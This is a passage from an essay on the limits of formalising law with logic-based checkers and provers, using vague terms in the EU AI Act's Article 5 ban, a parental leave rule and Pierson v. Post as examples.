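Many lawyers would say this approach misunderstands law. Whether a fox is "roaming free", a search "strictly necessary" or a harm "significant" depends on the case, and lawyers argue about what such terms mean while applying them. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld themselves reject a strict separation between applying rules and interpreting them. If they are right, whoever enters "strictly necessary = true" has already decided the case, and the proof adds little.

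*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* suggests handling vague terms with fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Someone still has to judge that a search is, for example, necessary to degree 0.7, and the police still need a yes-or-no answer on whether they may switch the cameras on.

A checker can handle the settled part of the law and refer the rest to people. A prover can help separate the two. If it can derive the verdict without any premise about the disputed term, the dispute doesn't matter in that case. For example, a chess program that uses no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques falls outside point (a) of Article 5, however "significant harm" is defined. A person needs to decide only if the verdict depends on the disputed term.

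For the prover to show that a system falls outside the ban, the formal rules must also state when the ban does not apply. Lawniczak's formula, like the parental leave rule, has an "if" but no "only if", so the prover could never clear the chess program.

How much the reply achieves depends on the law. Family benefits depend largely on ages, dates and incomes, so a program can settle most cases. Nearly every condition in point (a) of Article 5 requires judgment, so a checker could do little more than clear systems that are plainly outside it. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* predicts that the more concrete regulations and technical standards that follow the act will be more suitable for formalisation than the act itself.

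People can also be wrong about which questions are settled. Before *Pierson v. Post*, a programmer might have entered "wild animal = true" for every fox. The checker would have treated the question as settled, and nobody would have referred Post's argument to a judge.
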